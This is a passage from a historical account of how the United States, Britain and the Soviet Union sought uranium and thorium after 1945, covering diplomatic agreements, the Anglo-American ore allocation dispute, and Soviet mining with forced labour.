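In July 1947 Gullion reported that for well over a year Brazil had shown "little disposition to implement" the agreement. The United States had received no Brazilian thorium, and its rare-earth firms had received practically no monazite from anywhere. William Pawley, the American ambassador, had just met Brazil's new president, Eurico Dutra, and about six of his ministers. The Brazilians wanted technical help and a better price, and someone mentioned $75 a ton. Pawley could not say what grade of material this meant, but for raw sand it would have been more than double the 1945 price.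 He also expected Brazil to ask for processing facilities.

Secrecy was another obstacle. Pawley said the Brazilian Senate would have to ratify a new agreement, but Gullion said Washington would almost surely require a secret one. Gullion suggested that the United States might withhold aid and credits to put pressure on Brazil, or increase them as an inducement.

In a telegram late in 1947, printed as the U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Brazil*, Washington told its embassy to give formal notice that the United States would use its option to extend the agreement. The following April the Brazilian foreign minister proposed different terms, according to a cable in State Department records. Brazil would keep part of its output, treat the sand as far as possible before exporting it, and be free to comply with any United Nations plan for atomic control.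 The Brazilian government would ask its Congress for money to expropriate the existing mining concessions.

By 1950 the Americans were still asking for Brazil's entire exportable surplus of monazite, and at least 3,000 metric tons a year. But in their request, the U.S. State Department's *The United States Embassy to the Brazilian Foreign Office*, they now stressed the rare earths, which American industry and the armed forces needed. The thorium agreement had failed to secure supply. It may have done better at denying thorium to rivals, since they could not get monazite that stayed in Brazil as long as Brazil sold to no one else.

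### The Dutch East Indies

Controlling Brazil's thorium would achieve little if a rival could buy the same monazite sand in India or the Dutch East Indies. In March 1945, before Brazil had signed anything, the Americans and British decided that Britain should quickly reach an agreement with Travancore, the Indian state that had the monazite. Britain would also find out whether the Indies had enough thorium to justify approaching the Dutch. Groves thought this inquiry pointless because he wanted control of all thorium as a matter of principle. In early July he sent two representatives to London to hurry the British along.

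Helmreich knew that the Dutch had signed an agreement but could not find the text. Wiebes and Zeeman published the terms in 1991 in *Nederland en het Manhattan-project*, after days of searching uncovered the Dutch copy in a foreign ministry safe. Sir John Anderson, who was responsible for atomic matters in the British government, first approached the Dutch foreign minister, Eelco van Kleffens, on 12 July 1945. The two men and the American ambassador signed the agreement on 4 August, two days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

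The Netherlands promised to control its exports of thorium and monazite and to send them only to countries that the United States and Britain approved. In return the two governments would buy 200 tons of monazite a year (Wiebes and Zeeman do not specify the kind of ton), priced by thorium content. Even for good sand, the payment came to only about £1,650 a year. The agreement lasted three years, and the buyers could renew it six times, for a total of 21 years.

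None of the negotiators had reliable figures. The first draft provided for 300 tons of monazite a year with at least 6 per cent thorium, and for renewals up to 48 years. J. van den Broek then checked the numbers in The Hague. He advised van Kleffens and also ran Billiton, the tin company that would sell the monazite. He reported that the sand contained only 3 to 4 per cent thorium oxide, so under the draft the buyers would never have had to buy any. He also said that pre-war output had never exceeded 200 tons, but it had reached 668 tons in 1936. This mistake did not harm the buyers, because the export controls applied to any quantity.

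The Dutch constitution required the government to submit treaties to parliament and to report other agreements to it. Van Kleffens did neither. In the cabinet, he told only the prime minister and the minister for overseas territories, and he left his copy in a sealed envelope for his successor. In 1968 he admitted that this was the only time he had departed from the law, and said he had done so after long thought.

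Thirteen days after the Dutch signed the agreement, Indonesian nationalists declared independence, so the Dutch had promised control over islands they might lose. They delivered no monazite in the first three years. Mining recovered slowly, and the buyers lost interest in thorium as atomic research concentrated on uranium. In July 1947 the British asked for a sample. Their request reached a Dutch official who knew nothing of the agreement and forwarded it to a physics foundation, and the British waited a year for the sample.

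Even so, the two governments extended the agreement in April 1948. The U.S. State Department's note, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador of the Netherlands*, also proposed sending three engineers to survey the monazite on the islands of Billiton, Banka and Singkep. The buyers had thus controlled the deposit for nearly three years without knowing how large it was. Wiebes and Zeeman argue that the agreement was still valuable because nobody could use the thorium without Allied consent, but this was true only while the Dutch ruled the islands.

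### Travancore's embargo

Travancore, on India's south-western coast, was a princely state that ran its own internal affairs while Britain controlled its foreign relations. During the war it stopped exporting monazite at Britain's request, and by December 1945 mining had stopped too.

The British wanted the embargo so that their enemies could not get thorium. Sir C. P. Ramaswami Aiyar, Travancore's chief minister, kept it in place after the war because he wanted British and American firms to build a processing plant in Travancore. These firms had long shipped the raw sand abroad and processed it there, and Aiyar wanted the state to sell thorium compounds itself. He also hoped that access to monazite would win American and British support for Travancore's independence when Britain left India.

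The firms refused because processing the sand at home was more profitable. Britain had requested the embargo to keep monazite from other countries, but Aiyar used it as a bargaining tool and then exempted a French company, which began processing Travancore's monazite in Alsace in 1946. France was outside the Trust and had its own atomic energy commission.

In January 1947 Travancore announced that it would build a thorium factory with a British firm and export a limited quantity of monazite to Britain for a limited period. Gullion noted that by July the British had an agreement with India and had undertaken to pass on some material to the United States from time to time. India became independent in August and Travancore joined it, so any arrangement then depended on a national government with its own atomic plans.

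### Groves's warning about nationalization

Groves had anticipated part of this. According to the State Department minutes, he began his December 1945 report to the Combined Policy Committee by asking members to note "a trend towards the nationalisation of uranium throughout the world". By early 1947 Australia, New Zealand, France, Canada, Britain and the United States had passed laws that gave the state some control over atomic raw materials. That year van Kleffens and the physicist Hendrik Kramers drafted a Dutch bill under which any uranium or thorium taken from the ground would belong to the state.

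The Allies had encouraged the trend. Canada had expropriated Eldorado, and American and British negotiators had asked both the Dutch and the Swedes for state control of exports, because only a government could control exports regardless of who owned the mines, as in the Congo. But this also meant that the Trust had to bargain with ministers instead of companies. A company like Union Minière mostly wanted a good price and a secure contract. Ministers had to consider their parliaments, industries and neighbours, and the Trust had much less to offer them.

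### Portugal and Sweden

Portugal and Sweden had both stayed neutral in the war, and both had uranium. Groves told the same meeting that the Trust was still working to secure complete control of the Portuguese deposits, which he said were large enough for a country that controlled them to carry out extensive experimental work. A rival would need uranium for experiments before it needed any for bombs, so even a small deposit was worth keeping from it.

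In 1945, Groves estimated that Sweden and South Africa held all the large lower-grade uranium deposits that companies could mine fairly soon. According to Jonter's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (1999), American analysts ranked Sweden's uranium among the three or four most important sources in the world. They remembered that Sweden, as a neutral country, had sold iron ore to Germany during the war, and feared that it might sell uranium to the Soviet Union on the same grounds.

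Herschel Johnson, the American minister in Stockholm, flew to London to collect his instructions because Washington feared that someone might decipher a telegram. On 27 July 1945 he told Stig Sahlin, a senior official at the Swedish foreign ministry, that the American and British governments wanted an option on all of Sweden's uranium. They also wanted Sweden to put the ore under state control and ban its export. The ministry barely knew what uranium was, and consulted Manne Siegbahn, a Nobel laureate in physics.

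Johnson then negotiated with Östen Undén, who became foreign minister on 1 August. Johnson recorded in *Memorandum by the Minister in Sweden (Johnson)* (1945) that Undén readily accepted state control, since Swedish law already allowed the government to refuse export licences. Undén hesitated to promise anything to two foreign powers. After reading the Allied draft, he said it went "a long way".

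Johnson insisted that Sweden must not export uranium without American and British consent, because a later Swedish government could relax controls that rested on Swedish law alone. Undén asked whether he doubted that Sweden could resist pressure to grant licences. Johnson said he did not, but he feared that others, knowing Sweden had uranium, might be tempted to apply extreme pressure. "We danced warily around the subject of Russia," he wrote. Undén could have replied that the Soviet Union would have a much better reason to put pressure on Sweden if it discovered that the West held a secret option on the uranium.

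On 11 September the Swedes refused both the option and the veto over exports. In the passage that Wiebes and Zeeman quote, the government said that political considerations made it impossible to put such an option "in the hands exclusively of two of the great Powers of the world". Instead, Sweden promised to control uranium itself and gave certain guarantees about exports to other countries. It also promised orally to keep the Americans informed about its atomic programme.

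Jonter calls the outcome an agreement, while American diplomats later referred to it as a Swedish note. Sweden kept the final decision on exports, which Johnson had tried to prevent. The Americans and British were still satisfied because, according to Jonter, they believed the Soviet Union could now get Swedish uranium only by occupying the country, which they thought unlikely. They had kept the uranium from the Soviet Union without buying any, because Sweden's neutral government had its own reasons for not selling uranium to a great power.

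By the summer of 1948 Washington thought it might need Swedish ore, and asked its ambassador, Matthews, about the prospects. In *The Ambassador in Sweden (Matthews) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, he saw no likelihood that Sweden would agree to supply it. An embassy memorandum called the "definite abandonment" of neutrality indispensable to any agreement. Matthews had long urged Washington to withhold military equipment until Sweden moved closer to the West. Even if Sweden abandoned neutrality, the United States would probably have had to pay for the mines and supply the technology. The embassy advised against asking unless the need was urgent.

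Sweden also had the industry to use its own ore. Kolm, a coal-like rock found in shale, was its richest material and contained up to 0.5 per cent uranium. The embassy reported a plan to separate 3,000 tons of kolm a year and extract about nine tons of uranium, which the Swedes considered enough for one reactor. A later plant would process the shale itself and produce 20 to 35 tons of uranium a year for ten million kronor, then about $2.8 million. That much uranium was enough for roughly one plutonium bomb a year, although Matthews believed a military programme of any size would cost more than Sweden could afford.

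Sweden's progress was slower than planned. In 1948 a Swedish official told a British visitor that Sweden had solved extraction from the shale, "at least in principle", according to the U.S. State Department's *The British Embassy to the Department of State*. The extraction plant at Kvarntorp opened only in 1953, with a planned output of five tons a year, and Sweden had to borrow the uranium for its first reactor from France.

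Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, found from defence archives that Sweden's defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and that by 1955 the country had what he calls a latent capacity to make them. TIME, however, had described Swedish physicists after the war working as if the bomb "had never poisoned their science". Swedish scientists chose a reactor that ran on natural uranium, which also produces plutonium, because Sweden had its own ore. The assurances of 1945 covered exports and did not prevent Sweden from using its ore this way. A buyer can outbid rivals for ore that is for sale, but it has little influence over an owner that wants to keep its ore and knows how to use it.

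The United States later gained more influence over Sweden by selling it uranium. From the mid-1950s Swedish organizations could buy American enriched uranium on condition that they did not use it for weapons, and American officials inspected the sites that held it. In 1960 the US National Security Council judged that this dependence would make it hard for Sweden to produce its own bomb. Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb in 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though cost and opposition at home had also counted against the plans.

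### South Africa's gold mines

During the war American officials asked South Africa's prime minister, Jan Smuts, to investigate the country's uranium. By 1948 surveys had found it in almost every gold mine on the Witwatersrand, the mining district around Johannesburg.

South Africa's ore was far poorer in uranium than the Congo's, and nobody would have opened a mine for the uranium alone. But gold companies were already mining and crushing the rock, and a chemical plant could dissolve the uranium out of what was left once they had removed the gold. Gold sales covered the cost of mining, so uranium sales had to cover only the cost of extracting the uranium. Before the war, uranium had similarly been a by-product of mining for radium.

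The Americans and British agreed to buy South Africa's uranium oxide over many years, and they supplied technical help, steel and other scarce materials for the plants. South Africa set up an Atomic Energy Board in 1948 to oversee the business. Production began in 1952, and the first shipment reached the United States in April 1953. By 1959, 26 mines supplied ore to 17 uranium plants.

The Combined Development Agency, as the Trust was now called, received 3,173 short tons of uranium concentrates in 1952, about 62 per cent of them from the Congo. In 1953 American officials forecast a total of 7,500 short tons for 1955, with about 2,800 from South Africa and 1,700 from the Congo. By 1960 they expected 13,100 short tons a year, only 13 per cent of it from the Congo. Shipments from Shinkolobwe had already fallen sharply because open-pit mining had ended and the remaining ore was getting poorer,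 much as the Belgians had warned in 1951.

This was a great success for the American and British weapons programmes, but it also undermined the theory behind the Trust. According to Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in cold war Morocco*, geologists at the end of the war thought uranium was rare and lay mostly in a few rich deposits. If they had been right, a buyer could have hoped to collect most of it. But guaranteed purchases gave companies a reason to look for low-grade ore and build plants to treat it, in both Canada and South Africa. The Combined Policy Committee had discounted low-grade Soviet ore in 1945, yet within eight years its members were paying for uranium from low-grade ore on an industrial scale.

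The guarantees also created an industry that continued after the demand for it fell. By the end of the 1950s the United States had found enough uranium at home and told South Africa that it would stop buying, but agreed to spread the remaining deliveries out to 1967 while South Africa looked for other customers. South African scientists, many of whom had trained in the United States and Europe, later developed their own enrichment process. The pilot plant started up in 1975 and later supplied a weapons programme.

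| Country | Material | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Thorium in monazite | Purchase agreement of July 1945, with an option to extend | Almost no deliveries by mid-1947; Brazil sought new terms |
| India (Travancore) | Thorium in monazite | Export embargo, then British agreements | Some monazite went to France; control passed to independent India |
| Dutch East Indies | Thorium in monazite | Secret agreement of August 1945, renewable to 21 years | Legal control of exports; no deliveries in the first three years |
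| Portugal | Uranium | Trust operations to gain complete control | Still under way in December 1945 |
| Sweden | Uranium in shale and kolm | Request for an option and a veto over exports | Refused; Sweden promised its own export controls |
| South Africa | Uranium in gold-mine residues | Long-term purchases and technical help | Major supplier by the mid-1950s; world supply grew |

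## The dispute between the United States and Britain over the ore

The United States and Britain shared the cost of the Trust's uranium equally but had never agreed how to divide it. When the war ended, only the United States had plants that could use it in large amounts. Once Britain began its own atomic programme, each government needed something the other had. Britain wanted uranium and American technical information, while the Americans were running short of uranium.

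### The decision of 4 July 1945

The Combined Policy Committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, a month before the bombing of Hiroshima. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the Americans that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, according to extracts from the minutes in State Department files. The Quebec Agreement required this consent. The committee also decided that, while the war lasted, all uranium the Trust received would go to the United States for weapons against "the common enemy".

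The British members objected that this would leave Britain with no reserve. The committee noted the objection and agreed that the Trust would hold whatever the wartime weapons did not require. It also promised to review "all relevant factors" in future allocations. Japan surrendered six weeks later, and the decision no longer applied.

Britain did not ask for ore immediately. That autumn Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, told the committee that Britain would set up a research establishment with a pile. George Harrison, one of the Americans present, assumed that the British would now want to change the allocation. According to State Department minutes, the physicist Sir James Chadwick answered that it was too early to raise this because his government had not decided whether to produce bomb material on a large scale.

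### The British claim to half the ore

In November 1945 President Truman, Mackenzie King and Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, signed a short memorandum in Washington calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain soon announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the committee had to decide what the phrase meant and who would get the ore.

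The British members set out their case in a memorandum that the committee considered on 15 April 1946 and the State Department later printed. They first proposed that each government should receive what its approved programme required and that the Trust should hold the rest. An annex went further and proposed that half should go to the United States and half to Britain and Canada together. The British pointed out that this matched the way the two governments paid for the Trust. The division would cover everything the Trust received between Japan's surrender and the end of 1946.

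The British preferred equal shares. The United States had reactors and separation plants in operation, while Britain had only plans for them, so a division by need would have sent nearly all the ore to America.

The Americans wanted to divide the ore according to the capacity of each country's plants. This avoided leaving uranium idle in Britain while American plants ran short, but it penalized Britain for a wartime decision that had suited both countries. Attlee made a similar argument about information. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, Attlee told Truman in telegrams that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to help with its own programme. The American members were also reluctant to help build plutonium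 reactors in a country so exposed in a future war.

The British won the argument about ore for the time being. In July 1946 the two sides agreed to split all new ore equally as it became available, without committing themselves for later years. Arneson gives no tonnage for the settlement, but by late 1947 the British had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons, presumably of oxide. That was 32 times what Groves had thought was the smallest practicable working stock, and Britain had not yet built a large reactor.

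### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The British were losing the argument about information. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily over raw materials, where they benefited, but much less readily in areas where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic scientific information. He said that nobody had told him it included designs for a plutonium plant, and that he had not signed the memorandum on that understanding.

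Congress then made the decision itself by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned the sharing of industrial information. The ban also frustrated Belgium. According to State Department minutes, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Combined Policy Committee on 3 February 1947 that, under the act, the new Atomic Energy Commission would keep buying ore jointly with the British but would not take part in the committee's deliberations. Lilienthal and his fellow commissioners told Roger Makins that the law almost certainly forbade the exchange of vital information, whatever the British thought the wartime agreements had promised.

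The joint buying of ore continued after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but the exchange of information largely stopped. Congress probably had not intended to treat Britain so unevenly. Few legislators knew of the wartime agreements when they passed the Act.

American officials disagreed about how much the Act prohibited. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record a discussion of the question that November. Vannevar Bush thought some of what the British wanted might count as basic scientific information, which one clause allowed the commission to share. Herbert Marks, the commission's general counsel, answered that Congress had written the clause mainly to govern what the commission could declassify, not to permit secret exchanges with allies. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, was prepared to defend any exchange that benefited the United States,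 because the Act's stated purpose was to promote national security.

### Why the Americans reopened the talks

The committee did not meet for ten months after February 1947. Bush wrote in *British Plutonium Production*, a 1948 memorandum to Forrestal, that the Americans reopened negotiations when their raw material situation "became acute". Under the equal division, Britain was building up stocks of ore it could not yet use, while the American programme was not getting all it needed. John Derry of the Atomic Energy Commission later told two senators that without a new arrangement some of the commission's operations would have had to close.

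The Americans wanted to move the surplus out of Britain, get a larger share of the Congo's output and end the wartime agreements. They also wanted British support in negotiating for South African uranium. Britain did not own that ore but had some influence over it as the senior member of the Commonwealth.

Some members of Congress proposed making uranium a condition of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Robert Lovett, who had succeeded Acheson, opposed this because he thought no British government could hand over something so valuable for a sum that would hardly affect its financial crisis. South Africa was not in the aid programme, and Belgium already had dollars. Lovett also feared that the demand would damage American relations with Europe.

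The State Department also did not want to trade information for ore. But Edmund Gullion, its official for atomic affairs, pointed out that the British would have little reason to continue the talks, let alone disperse their stockpile, if the negotiators could not discuss information at all. Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, reported that British and Canadian scientists had asked for rather little. The Americans decided to discuss information without promising a set amount of it for a set amount of uranium.

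The talks opened on 10 December 1947. According to State Department minutes, Lovett told the British and Canadians that the Americans had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on aid to Europe. He made no threat, but the British could infer that the subject might come up in that debate if the talks failed.

In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, his report to the congressional committee on atomic energy, Lovett (1948) said the British arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of the stockpile. He said the Americans persuaded them by describing the shortage frankly and arguing that no part of the Western world could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. The British went home halfway through the talks to consult their superiors and returned ready to release some of the uranium. Lovett's explanation is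 plausible, but it also reflected well on his negotiators. The prospect of uranium clauses in the aid legislation may have mattered as much.

### The modus vivendi of January 1948

On 7 January 1948 the Combined Policy Committee adopted a modus vivendi, an informal working arrangement, by recording it in its minutes. The arrangement gave the United States all the Congo's output for 1948 and 1949. The Americans also received 250 tons that had been on their way to Britain. If they needed more, it would come from the unprocessed ore in Britain that the committee had not yet allocated.

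An annex set out what each programme required. It does not specify the kind of ton, but elsewhere it counts uranium as oxide.

| Requirement, 1948 and 1949 | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Use in each year | 2,547 tons, including 370 to load a new pile | Not listed |
| Loading of two new piles | Not applicable | 600 tons |
| Material in processing | 2,800 tons | 770 tons |
| Reserve | 2,547 tons, falling to 2,176 | 660 tons |

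Britain required 2,030 tons. If all of that had to come from the stockpile of 3,200 tons, about 1,170 tons remained for the Americans, who could not take it all at once. At the end of each quarter, officials would compare the American reserve with the agreed minimum and earmark enough British ore to make up any shortfall. They would review shipments each autumn, but could send ore sooner if American stocks fell below seven months' supply.

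This was essentially the American principle of 1946. Ore would now go to whichever programme could use it, and Britain could no longer build up a large surplus because it had paid half the bill. But the definition of need was generous to the Americans, whose reserve and material in processing together amounted to more than two years' use.

Britain also gave up its right to be consulted on the use of the bomb. The modus vivendi cancelled every earlier atomic agreement between the three governments, with a few exceptions such as the Trust agreement and a memorandum on patents. This ended the Quebec Agreement, in which the United States and Britain had promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Lovett told Congress that the "embarrassing political provisions" were gone. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was relieved.

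The modus vivendi put nothing in place of this right, though the right's value is debatable. The only time it mattered, in July 1945, Britain gave its consent. Two wartime leaders had made the promise in secret, and a later president might have ignored it in an emergency. But Britain was much closer to the Soviet Union than the United States was, and had good reason to want a say before an atomic war began.

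The cancellation freed Britain from the American president's power over its share in commercial atomic energy. But Britain also lost Roosevelt's written promise of September 1944 that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat.

In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. One was the design of natural uranium reactors that put their heat to use, according to State Department minutes. Lilienthal had suggested radiation safety and chemical extraction as possible subjects when the talks opened. At the January meeting he warned that the areas were broad and that officials would have to check individual topics against the law. Lovett told Congress that the terms were "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the United States stood to learn more than it gave.

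The informal arrangement let the Americans avoid a treaty, as the wartime executive agreements had. In April 1946 the British had suggested basing cooperation on the committee's minutes. The American members refused, saying that any change to the Quebec Agreement would have to be reported to the United Nations, which registers international agreements. In 1948 the Americans used a method much like the one the British had suggested to abolish the Quebec Agreement.

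It also let the British government say little in public. In October 1949 a member of parliament asked what agreements existed on the atomic bomb. Christopher Mayhew, a Foreign Office minister, replied that cooperation rested on the committee's arrangements rather than on formal agreements, according to Hansard (1949), the parliamentary record. He did not mention the signed Trust agreement of 1944, which the modus vivendi had expressly kept in force.

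### Canada's position

Canada's seat on the Combined Policy Committee let it help divide the Congo's uranium without putting Eldorado's output into the common pool. It therefore had less at stake than the United States or Britain, and it avoided taking sides in public.

In the spring of 1946 Attlee urged Mackenzie King to support the British reading of "full and effective cooperation". King declined, and his embassy instead sent the Americans a letter saying that Canada had given them full information on all its atomic work and that an American official was stationed permanently at Chalk River. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, took the letter as a way to avoid interpreting the phrase at all. It could also be read as a hint that the Americans should be equally open, but King did not press the point.

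In the 1947 talks the Canadians sat on the British side of the table, though Lovett understood that they had spoken in favor of the American case in London. They had earlier supported the American objection to the British proposal of April 1946.

The modus vivendi improved Canada's formal position. Canada had not signed the Quebec Agreement, but its ambassador accepted the new arrangement on equal terms with the United States and Britain. The Americans also agreed to supply Canada with uranium metal, up to the equivalent of 20 tons of oxide a year. In return, the committee would now consider "all supplies available to any of the three governments" when it allocated ore. Canadian uranium was still outside the Trust, but it would affect how much Canada or its partners could claim from other sources.

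### Who gained

The United States gained the most. In a retrospective account, probably written to prepare for the Bermuda Conference of 1953, Arneson said that the United States had consistently obtained most of the available ore, and that British stocks had fallen to what current operations required. He also conceded that the Americans had been more restrictive with information than the British would have liked. He had no reason to exaggerate that complaint, so his admission is good evidence that Britain got less than it had hoped for.

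Britain had traded ore, which it could not easily get back once shipped, for an American promise to share information over several years. The Americans could decide topic by topic how much to release. As its surplus of ore shrank, Britain also had less leverage to press for more information.

But the Americans did not use their position to stop the British programme. The allocations left enough uranium in Britain for two piles. When Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that he had discovered the British were working on atomic weapons, Bush wrote in reply that nobody at the American meetings of 1947 had expected them to refrain. He pointed out that the papers before the committee openly described the two piles as being for making plutonium. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

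The shortage behind the quarrel also eased. Arneson noted that joint buying, which continued throughout the dispute, greatly increased the supply for both countries. Britain therefore had more uranium after giving up its surplus than had seemed likely in 1948.

The Soviet Union may also have benefited, because Donald Maclean, the Soviet agent at the British Embassy, was one of the committee's joint secretaries and helped to draft the modus vivendi. The annex on allocations revealed far more about American bomb production than the Belgian agreement that Marshall refused to publish two months later. The Americans planned to use about 2,177 tons a year, apart from the load for a new pile. If these were short tons of oxide and all of it went into making plutonium, they were enough for about 70 bombs of the 1945 type.

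## How the Soviet Union obtained uranium

The Combined Development Trust could buy uranium or reserve it by contract, but it could do neither with the uranium that Germany had acquired during the war. In the spring of 1945, much of that uranium lay in the path of the Soviet army. American forces removed some and bombed a factory that held more. Soviet search teams still found enough to start the Soviet Union's first reactors, and by the end of 1948 mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe had supplied more than three times that amount.

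### Stassfurt and Oranienburg

Union Minière's staff in Brussels supplied much of Germany's uranium. Coolsaet estimates that they delivered roughly 1,200 short tons of ore. In April 1945 a large stock of Belgian ore was at Stassfurt, in the part of central Germany that the Allies had already assigned to the Soviet occupation zone.

Groves's intelligence unit in Europe, the Alsos mission, followed the advancing armies to find German atomic scientists, documents and uranium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). On 17 April its military commander, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, seized the Stassfurt ore to keep it from the Soviet Union. The History.com article *Americans seize 1,100 pounds of uranium* (2009) gives this date and motive, but 1,100 pounds can't be right, because that much would have fitted in one truck and Big Think reports that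 the Americans spent two weeks trucking the ore out.

The Auer company had made uranium metal for the German atomic project at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which also lay in the future Soviet zone. American bombers attacked the town on 15 March 1945. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who tracked the Soviet atomic programme, listed the raid among the measures the Americans and British took to stop German atomic knowledge and materials from spreading, and wrote in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that it destroyed the plant. For a long time, though, most writers believed that the targets were an aircraft factory and a railway yard.

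The raid did not destroy the uranium. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, reports that a Soviet team found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide in the bombed works, along with technical specifications and descriptions of the process. Soviet workers then removed everything "that was not nailed down or riveted". They also took the company's chief scientist, Nikolaus Riehl, who flew to Moscow with his family and some of his staff on 9 June. Bombs can wreck furnaces and buildings, but uranium oxide doesn't burn and can be collected afterwards. Removing the ore by truck, as Pash did at Stassfurt, was a much surer way to keep it from a rival.

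### What the Soviet teams found

The Soviet Union badly needed this uranium. In May 1945 Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, where the physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the atomic research, had only seven tons of uranium oxide. That spring the NKVD, the Soviet security police, counted 430 tons of available ore, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021). Ore from Tiuia-Muiun, the country's first uranium mine, contained 0.14 to 4.52 per cent oxide, and at those grades 430 tons would have yielded only about 0.6 to 19 tons of oxide.

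In early 1943 the Soviet government's purchasing agent ordered several hundred pounds of uranium compounds from the United States. American officials at first refused, but Groves had the order approved because he thought a refusal would reveal that the United States had a use for uranium. He also hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The Soviet Union eventually received about 300 kilograms of uranium compounds and 10 kilograms of uranium metal.

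In March 1945 Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the NKVD, proposed sending teams to Germany to look for atomic equipment and scientists. Nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually went, at a time when Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than 100 staff. Oleynikov concludes that research in Moscow must have almost stopped for about two months.

Two Soviet physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, set out to find the Belgian uranium. At a factory in Berlin, a bookkeeper directed them to a building where people had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of it, but not where it had gone. The physicists asked Soviet military counterintelligence to arrest the head of the firm's Belgian office, who gave up the name of a town, Neustadt, after a night of interrogation. Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten in the Soviet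 zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine before they reached Neustadt am Glewe, where they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tannery warehouse.

Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the teams had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a study by a former Soviet economist, puts the amount at only about 100 tons. Kurchatov's figure is more credible because he was writing soon after the event about material that his own reactors would use, and because the stocks at Oranienburg and Neustadt alone came to about 200 tons.

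### The mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe

Before the war the Soviet government had little interest in uranium. It banned most private enterprise, so the country had no prospectors like Gilbert LaBine, who hoped to get rich from radium. Scientists had to do the prospecting themselves and persuade officials to pay for it. According to Mellor, extracting uranium from the country's poor ore cost ten times as much as producing any other metal. The Soviet Union had only 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940.

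Stalin's government ordered work on a uranium industry in November 1942 and reopened the Taboshar mine in what is now Tajikistan. Prospectors found no new deposits in 1943 or 1944. The NKVD took over the mines in December 1944. In April 1945 the mines had only 565 workers, including builders, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried ore down from the Pamir Mountains. In May 1945 the government grouped the Central Asian operations into an enterprise called Combine No. 6.

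The other mines were in countries that the Soviet army had occupied. The old Joachimsthal mine in Czechoslovakia, now called by its Czech name, Jáchymov, began sending uranium ore to the Soviet Union almost at once. British intelligence learned in 1946 that a ten-ton railway wagon left the district every ten days for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where Riehl's group was making uranium metal. In Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, the Soviet company Wismut opened mines on a much larger scale. Bulgaria and Poland also supplied some ore.

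Shamberg collected annual figures from Russian histories of the uranium industry. The figures are for uranium metal, presumably in metric tons, and combine all four foreign countries into one total.

| Year | Central Asia (tons of uranium) | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland (tons of uranium) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Not listed | 60.3 | Not listed |
| 1947 | 66.0 | 209.0 | 275.0 |
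| 1948 | 135.7 | 446.9 | 582.6 |
| 1949 | 200.3 | 978.5 | 1,178.8 |
| 1950 | 258.1 | 1,623.2 | 1,881.3 |

Foreign mines supplied about three-quarters of the Soviet Union's uranium in 1947 and 1948, and more than four-fifths in 1949 and 1950. These shares are slightly too high because the foreign figures count all the uranium in the ore, including some that refiners would have lost, while the Central Asian figures count only the uranium in finished concentrate.

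The Trust had not expected Eastern Europe to supply uranium on this scale, and Groves had not included Saxony among the likely places for new discoveries. In 1947 the four countries supplied roughly fifteen times Joachimsthal's annual output before the war. Wismut's *State within the GDR state* gives the company's total production as 216,350 metric tons of uranium over 45 years, nearly thirty times the amount in all the oxide that the Manhattan Project had acquired by the end of 1946.

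### Forced labour and cost

Groves had doubted that anyone could exploit the Soviet Union's own ore without completely disregarding the cost, and the Soviet government came close to disregarding it. In 1947 Combine No. 6 processed 176,600 tons of ore to obtain 66 tons of uranium, or nearly 2,700 tons of ore per ton of uranium. In 1948 it needed about 1,850 tons. Each ton of the ore in Sengier's barrels on Staten Island contained more than a thousand times as much uranium as the Combine recovered from a ton of its ore.

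The Soviet Union could work such poor ore only by using a great deal of labour. Combine No. 6 had more than 18,000 employees by the start of 1950, and the NKVD also made prisoners work in the mines and mills. Bártík and Šedivý date the camps for German prisoners of war at Jáchymov to 1946–1950 and the forced-labour camps there to 1949–1951. In Saxony, the Soviet occupation authorities ordered employment offices to send workers and threatened those who refused with strict penalties. More than 100,000 people worked for Wismut by the end of the 1940s. The company now calls its early years a "wild" period of unrestrained exploitation.

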